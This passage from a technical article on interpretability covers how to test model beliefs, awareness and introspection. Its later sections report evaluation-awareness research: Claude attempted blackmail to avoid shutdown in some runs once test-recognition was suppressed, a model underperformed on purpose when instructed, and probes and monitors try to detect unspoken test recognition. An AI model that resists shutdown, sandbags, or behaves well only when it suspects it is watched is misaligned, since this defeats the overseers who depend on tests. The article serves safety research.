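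| Use | The model relies on the state to decide what to write | No, this takes a change to the state |

Accuracy alone is not enough, because it may reflect a confound in the data. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested Azaria and Mitchell's probes, whose data contained no negations. On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements. Coherence alone is not enough either, because statements true in an imaginary world follow the same logic as statements true in this one.

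To test whether a model uses a fact, a researcher could push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model relies on that state, it should stop recommending an umbrella for a walk in the rain. A similar test works for two-hop questions, in which a bridge entity connects the two facts. Zhang and colleagues replaced their model's state for the bridge entity with its state for the same entity from another context. Late in training, the model usually still answered correctly, while replacing the state with noise lowered its accuracy. The model was therefore using that state to find the next fact.

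Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards to linear probes. They report that the probes were highly accurate in large models, and that changing the models' internal states along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. The probes were uniform across subjects when trained on diverse data, but only moderately coherent.

### Negation, conjunction and implication

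If a probe's scores are probabilities, they have to satisfy

$$P(\text{not } A) = 1 - P(A), \qquad P(A) \le P(B) \ \text{ if } A \text{ implies } B,$$

$$\max\big(0,\; P(A)+P(B)-1\big) \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min\big(P(A),P(B)\big).$$

The last line has the same form as the bounds on joint accuracy. A probe that scores two statements at 0.8 and 0.7 has to score their conjunction between 0.5 and 0.7. Checking these rules requires no labels.

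The result also depends on how the model's probabilities are read. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measures how far a model's answers depart from the rule for negation. For Qwen3.8-27B, the departure was 0.293 using first-token probabilities and 0.122 using probabilities the model stated in words. Both figures come from the model's outputs, so an internal probe might do better or worse.

A probe that scores every claim at 0.5 obeys the negation rule perfectly but is useless. Mohammad and Hasan, in *Coherence Under Commitment*, warn that a model can look consistent by committing to neither a claim nor its denial, so they measure commitment as well as consistency.

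A simple test of implication uses opposed statements about two numbers, similar to those Gorbett and colleagues used to look for shared errors. *How High Is 0.6?* cites probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements. Accuracy was 7% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 55% for the 70-billion-parameter version. At 7%, the probe misclassified nearly every statement, as it would if it had learned whether the first number was larger.

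*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes probes trained on single statements and tested on pairs joined by "and" or "or". It reports that such probes can transfer to pairs, but it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is too weak a test of coherence. For example, a probe could give true statements 0.9 and false ones 0.1, and score every pair by averaging its parts. Pairs would then score 0.9 if both parts are true, 0.5 if only one is, and 0.1 if neither is. The AUROC would be 1 for both "and" and "or", even though the probe ignores the connecting word. Checking the bounds would reveal the error, because a pair joined by "and" can score no higher than its lower-scoring part, which is 0.1 for a mixed pair.

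*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that checking statements two at a time can also miss a contradiction. Suppose a probe gives each of three statements a probability of 0.5 and each conjunction of two of them a probability of zero. Every pair satisfies the bounds, but the three probabilities add up to 1.5, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements cannot add up to more than 1.

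These tests are stricter when the questions are asked in separate chats. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) collects related probabilities both in separate chats and in a single one. In a single chat, a model can adjust its later answers to match its earlier ones, so coherence there is a weaker finding than coherence across separate chats.

### A test for joint use

1. Choose questions with one clear bridge entity, such as the director of *Jaws*. Where the training text is searchable, drop any question whose subject and answer appear together in it. Otherwise, drop those that a database links directly, as Detkov and colleagues did with Wikidata. The database check is weaker, because a text can mention a film and a year that no database connects.
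2. Ask about each part in a separate run, in several wordings, and keep the question only if the model gets both parts right throughout.
3. Ask about each part again after some unrelated text. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) reports that models can lose facts they had answered with perfect consistency after mild interference from the context. Such a loss could pass for a failure to combine facts.
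4. Ask the combined question twice, once requiring an immediate answer and once allowing written reasoning. Report any filler text.
5. Change the link and keep the subject, for instance by asking when the composer of *Jaws* was born, after confirming those facts too. If the model still gives the director's year, it has probably gone straight from the film to the year.
6. State the facts in the prompt under invented names. If the model fails even then, the problem may lie in the form of the question.

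Suppose, as an invented example, that a model knows both facts needed for 600 of 1,000 questions. Answering immediately, it gets 330 of the 600 right, or 55%. When the researcher changes the link, the model still gives the original answer for 60, or 10%. If shortcuts decide its answers to the original questions equally often, it combines the facts for about 45% of the pairs. If it gets 582 right with written reasoning, it can combine 97% of the pairs, but about half of them only by writing out the steps.

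## Estimating what a model is aware of at one moment

To answer a two-hop question without writing out the steps, a model needs to have the result of the first step active while it takes the second. So what it can combine depends partly on how much it can have active at once. In a purely functional sense, a model is aware of something if, during the current run, it can report it and use it for whatever the task requires. Philosophers call this access consciousness. Measuring it doesn't require a view on whether the model experiences anything.

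A model can use information without being aware of it in this sense. To continue a text whose lines all have about the same width, it must track how many characters each line contains. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eleven such texts and read its states with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words a state disposes the model to say. The model broke its lines at about the right place, but almost no number words appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the character count, number words appeared at twenty positions in one text, and the model answered "46". When they replaced the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, the answer changed to "65", but the same replacement did not change where the model broke a line. The model used the count in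 both tasks, but the count was active as a reportable number only when the model was asked for it.

### How many word directions are active

At each layer, the lens gives every single-token word a direction $v_i$. There are more words than numbers in a state, so many different combinations of directions could reproduce the same state. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a short combination, with no negative weights:

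$$h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0 .$$

Adding any direction, even a meaningless one, improves the approximation a little. The researchers therefore raised $K$ until another word direction helped less than a random direction would. The resulting $K$ was close to zero in the first third of the layers and levelled off at a median of about 25 in the middle layers.

These 25 or so directions explain little of the variance in the states, never more than 10 percentage points above what random directions would explain. Much of the remaining variance seems to come from bookkeeping, such as marking the first digit of a page range in a citation.

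This small share strongly affects what the model can report. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split the representation of each concept into a part made of word directions, which held 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Replacing the first part with that of another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder at the same strength did so in 5%.

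Word directions also carry intermediate results. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered "8". When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in its internal states, it answered "6". Such replacements changed the answer as intended for 70% of 50 two-hop prompts.

### Words and ideas

A count of 25 word directions can differ from the number of ideas, because several directions may belong to one idea, and an idea without a single-token name may have no direction of its own. To better estimate the number of separate ideas, Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words. At every comma, they counted how many of the listed words ranked among the top 25 in the lens in at least one middle layer.

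When the words in a list were unrelated, about six of those already read were present at any comma, however long the list became. Only one or two were present at a single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly all 80 were present after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. After "shark" alone, the lens listed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". The model could not have been remembering words it had not read, so the long list of animals is better understood as one idea, the category, spread over many word directions. When an animal list switched to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals.

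Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, interpret these results as showing one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in all. In the theory that inspired the study, which the two neuroscientists helped develop, the brain makes a small selection of information available to all its specialised processes. They note that 25 would far exceed the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory, but suspect that counting output words inflates the number, since several words can describe aspects of the same thing.

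Their lower figures are more plausible, but they also depend on the method. The count would fall with a stricter cut-off than the top 25 and rise with a looser one. The figure of six also combines layers, so one word may be present early in the model's computation and another only later.

A word that drops out of the lens is still available to the model, because attention can reach the position where the model read it. A model may therefore be able to repeat a long list even though only a few of the list's words are active at any one comma. Six is an estimate of how many words are active at one position, and it is a poor guide to how much the model could report if asked.

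### Two tasks at once

In people, holding one thing in mind can interfere with holding another. Dehaene and Naccache suggested looking for the same interference in Claude, and Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment to test for it. They had the model copy a fixed sentence while concentrating on two other things, then checked whether both appeared among the top ten lens words at the same copied token.

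When both things were concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, they hardly interfered with each other. At tokens where one appeared, the other also appeared 46% of the time, compared with an estimated 53% without interference. The researchers got this estimate by pairing readings from separate prompts, each with only one of the instructions.

The result was different when one of the tasks was arithmetic, such as $3^2-2$. The concept (a fruit) and the computed answer shared a token only 9% of the time, compared with 29% expected, and were mostly active at different tokens. The answer reached the top five somewhere in the copied sentence in 95% of trials when arithmetic was the only task, and in 72% when the model also had to think about a fruit. A fixed number of slots therefore cannot describe the model's capacity, which depends on what the model is doing with the contents.

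### Why separate runs overstate what was present together

Suppose a researcher puts four different questions before the same passage, one per run, and finds 25 active word directions each time. Ten are the same in every run and the other 15 are specific to the question. The numbers are invented. Across the four runs there are $10 + 4 \times 15 = 70$ different directions, though no run had more than 25. In general, if $A_q$ is the set of contents active under question $q$, then

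$$\Big|\bigcup_q A_q\Big| \;\ge\; \max_q |A_q| ,$$

and the two sides are equal only if one run already contained everything found in the others.

Claude's active words changed in this way in the paired-question experiment, where the question came first. Even when the question comes last, the states at the question and in the answer differ between runs, so an evaluator cannot add up what was active there across runs either.

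The total of 70 is a fair count of what the model can become aware of across different questions. To learn which contents are present together, a researcher has to read all of them at the same position in the same run. Knowing how often each one appears is not enough, as the examples of the fruit and the sum show.

### Asking the model about its own states

When a model is asked what it is aware of, its answer may be something it has learned to say rather than a report of its internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tests this by changing a model's states and checking whether its account changes too. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic calculated a direction for a concept, for example by subtracting the states for ordinary text from those for text in capitals. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the direction to its states, and asked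 whether it noticed anything.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that, at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and identified an injected concept about 20% of the time. The production models made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. A "yes" is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" is only weak evidence against one. If half of all trials included an injection, so would 44% of the trials in which the model said "no".

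The injection might also make the model answer "yes" without noticing anything. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested this on a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought in a sentence, and measured how much the injection raised the logit for "YES" relative to "NO". When they counted a rise above the usual level as detection, accuracy was 97.3% at the best setting.

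They then made the same injections while asking questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the setting with 97.3% accuracy, the injection raised "YES" by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for the factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999. The injection had made the model more inclined to say yes to any question. But "NO" normally led by 3.96, so on average the model would still have answered "NO".

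Hahami and colleagues injected a change into a model's internal states for one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A general shift towards answering "yes" could not explain this, because the model had to choose among ten sentences. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after roughly the first ten of the model's 32 layers. The model's answers therefore depend on the altered states. But an injection in these early layers is close to changing the words, so the model may only be picking out the sentence that reads oddly.

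Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each, the models reported an injection in 54% and 32% of their coherent answers, respectively, and they never reported one when nothing had been injected. Injection did little to shift the models towards answering "yes" to plain factual questions, but it had more effect on stranger questions. At one of the best settings, Qwen said in 29% of cases that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so it does seem to detect some injections.

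The models were much worse at identifying the injected concept, naming it correctly in at most 14% of coherent answers. About three quarters of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but don't reliably identify it. Some of the correct answers may come from the injection itself, which makes the model more likely to output the injected word. A model's own account of which concepts are active is therefore weak evidence, even when the model correctly reports a change.

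### Recognising a test

These measurements are useful in safety testing because a model that recognises a test (called evaluation awareness) may behave better than it would in real use. Gurnee and colleagues studied a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. The model wrote that it was in a test in 71% of runs and attempted blackmail in none of 180. The researchers then removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from the model's internal states. After this change, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

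Making those words harder for the model to produce would be expected to cause part of the drop to 3%. The attempts at blackmail are better evidence that recognising the test had influenced the model's behaviour. In most runs, the model still refused to blackmail, usually on ethical grounds.

The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often a model mentions a test unprompted. Researchers can also ask it. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance when asked. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results from the UK AI Security Institute in which the two measures moved in opposite directions:

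| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested, unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The newer model noticed tests about a fifth as often as the older one, judging by what the models wrote unprompted, but more than three times as often judging by their answers to questions about testing. Neither measure shows how many tests a model recognised while it was working, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it, and a question about testing may lead it to recognise a test it hadn't recognised before.

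The measures sometimes agree. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, across six open models, mentions of testing tended to rise as the internal distinction between tests and real use became clearer. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes mentions of testing as significantly more frequent than in earlier models. It adds that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this awareness has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

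### What probes detect

Probes avoid the problem of prompting the model with a question. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using contrasting statements about testing and deployment. The probe they used for most experiments separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.517 for a random direction. The 0.816 is probably a little high, because they chose the probe's layer by its score on the same dataset.

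Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four sets of prompts for testing deception. It classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in these sets as test-like. These percentages depend on a threshold that they had fitted to the first dataset and reused on the rest. If ordinary prompts of the same length and format also score higher, the threshold will flag too many prompts as test-like.

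It is unclear whether the model acted on what the probe detected. Llama's accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 58.6% to 15.6% when it was told to underperform. Pushing its internal states along the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%.

To judge a probe properly, a researcher needs to know which prompts the model recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues tried to label prompts this way by training Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents that describe models putting the sign § in an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then taught the model to stop discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning. The sign appeared in nearly all its answers to MMLU exam questions and in 15% of its answers to real user requests. When the system prompt stated that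 there was no evaluation, the sign appeared in less than 1% of answers on every dataset tested.

The researchers then tried to use methods built on the original model to predict the sign from the model's states before the sign appeared. Just before the reasoning began, the median AUROC across four datasets was 0.66 for the best of ten probes, 0.72 for the best of 22 lens scores, and 0.63 for the best use of a decoder that answers questions about states. On one dataset, all three were close to 0.5. On another, the prompt's first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, so a high score there may have little to do with awareness. The researchers also chose the best versions after seeing their scores, which inflates the medians somewhat.

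The sign is an imperfect label too. On one set of tasks with tools, it appeared in only 0.4% of answers even when the system prompt told the model that it was being evaluated. It tracked the model's recognition of exam-like questions but not its suspicions about why someone was making a request, so a probe that detected such a suspicion would be scored as wrong. The experiment shows that these methods cannot yet reliably predict the sign, but it leaves some doubt about how badly they detect awareness.

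### Combining written mentions with probe results

Suppose a model mentions being tested in 10% of runs, and a probe flags 25%. If the probe flags every run with a mention, 25% of runs have at least one of the two signs. If it flags none of them, 35% do. For shares $a$ and $b$, the bounds are

$$\max(a,b) \;\le\; P(\text{at least one sign}) \;\le\; \min(1,\,a+b).$$

Anyone with the individual runs can count the overlap and get the exact figure. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports this overlap for one set of behavioural tests. There was only internal evidence of awareness in 6.5% of the model's turns, only a written mention in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%, for a total of 7.6%. The internal evidence was unclear in another 9.4%, so the total could be as high as 17%.

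The overlap also gives a rough check on the internal method. The model mentioned a test in $0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1\%$ of turns, and the internal method clearly detected awareness in only about a quarter of those turns. It may have missed awareness in the rest, or some of the mentions may have been passing remarks. The figures also depend on whether turns or transcripts are counted. The summary gives about 29% for whole transcripts, presumably because each contains several turns.

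Counting every flagged run as a case of awareness ignores the probe's mistakes. Let $\pi$ be the true share of runs in which the model is aware of being tested, $s$ the probe's sensitivity, meaning the share of those runs that it flags, and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of all other runs that it flags. The flagged share is then

$$b = s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{b-f}{s-f} .$$

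If a probe flags 25% of runs, with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate, the estimated share of runs in which the model is aware is $\pi = (0.25 - 0.05)/(0.80 - 0.05)$, or about 27%. The model would then be aware in 267 of 1,000 runs. The probe would flag 213 of these and 37 of the other 733, for a total of 250. The correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests uses the same formula, with perfect sensitivity and the rate of lucky guesses in place of the false alarm rate.

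The 27% covers all runs, including those in which the model mentions the test, so adding the 10% to it could count some runs twice. If every mention reflects real awareness, the model is aware without saying so in about 17% of runs.

The correction also increases the standard error. With 1,000 independent runs, a flagged share of 25% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Dividing by $s - f$ raises it to 1.8, before allowing for any uncertainty in the two error rates.

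False alarms matter most when awareness is rare. Gurnee and colleagues report that, across about 94,000 positions from audits of Opus 4.6, descriptions from natural-language autoencoders indicated unspoken awareness of a test at 198. If those were the only true cases, a probe with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 4,850 positions, and only about 3% of the flags would be correct. A simple lens score separated the 198 from other positions with an AUROC of 0.853. But both methods use the same internal states, and the descriptions often contain unsupported claims, so their agreement does not establish the error rates of either method.

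### Error rates measured on other material

The formula works only if $s$ and $f$ describe the probe's performance on the runs being judged. Researchers often measure them on easier material, such as prompts that state whether the model is talking to a user or an evaluator. Suppose the probe had 80% sensitivity and 5% false alarms on such prompts and then flagged 25% of a set of realistic runs. The researcher would report 27%, even if the probe's error rates were different on those runs.

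| Sensitivity on the realistic runs | False alarms on the realistic runs | True share of aware runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 27% |
| 80% | 15% | 15% |
| 80% | 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 5% | 44% |

A probe will probably raise more false alarms if ordinary requests in the new set are long or look like exam questions, and it will probably be less sensitive if the tests are subtler than those used for training. In the experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, the probes trained on openly contrasting prompts had median AUROCs of only 0.45 to 0.56. When a probe's AUROC is 0.5, its sensitivity and false alarm rate are typically about equal, so the formula divides by nearly zero and the flagged share provides no information about $\pi$.

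Labelling prompts by their source causes a different error. Suppose a probe detects awareness perfectly, but the model recognises only 60% of the benchmark prompts used to measure sensitivity. The probe will flag only that 60%, so a researcher who assumes the model was aware on every benchmark prompt will record a sensitivity of 60%. If the probe then flags 25% of new runs, which is the true rate of awareness, the correction will raise the estimate to $0.25/0.60$, or 42%.

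The error rates should therefore come from runs similar to those being judged, with labels for what the model recognised. Ordinary user requests can help estimate false alarms, though some users test models. Runs in which the model mentions a test can help estimate sensitivity, though a probe may detect recognition more easily in those runs than in runs where the model stays silent. When neither rate is known precisely, a range is better than a single estimate. If sensitivity is between 50% and 80%, and the false alarm rate is between 5% and 15%, then a flagged share of 25% is compatible with the model recognising a test in 15% to 44% of runs.
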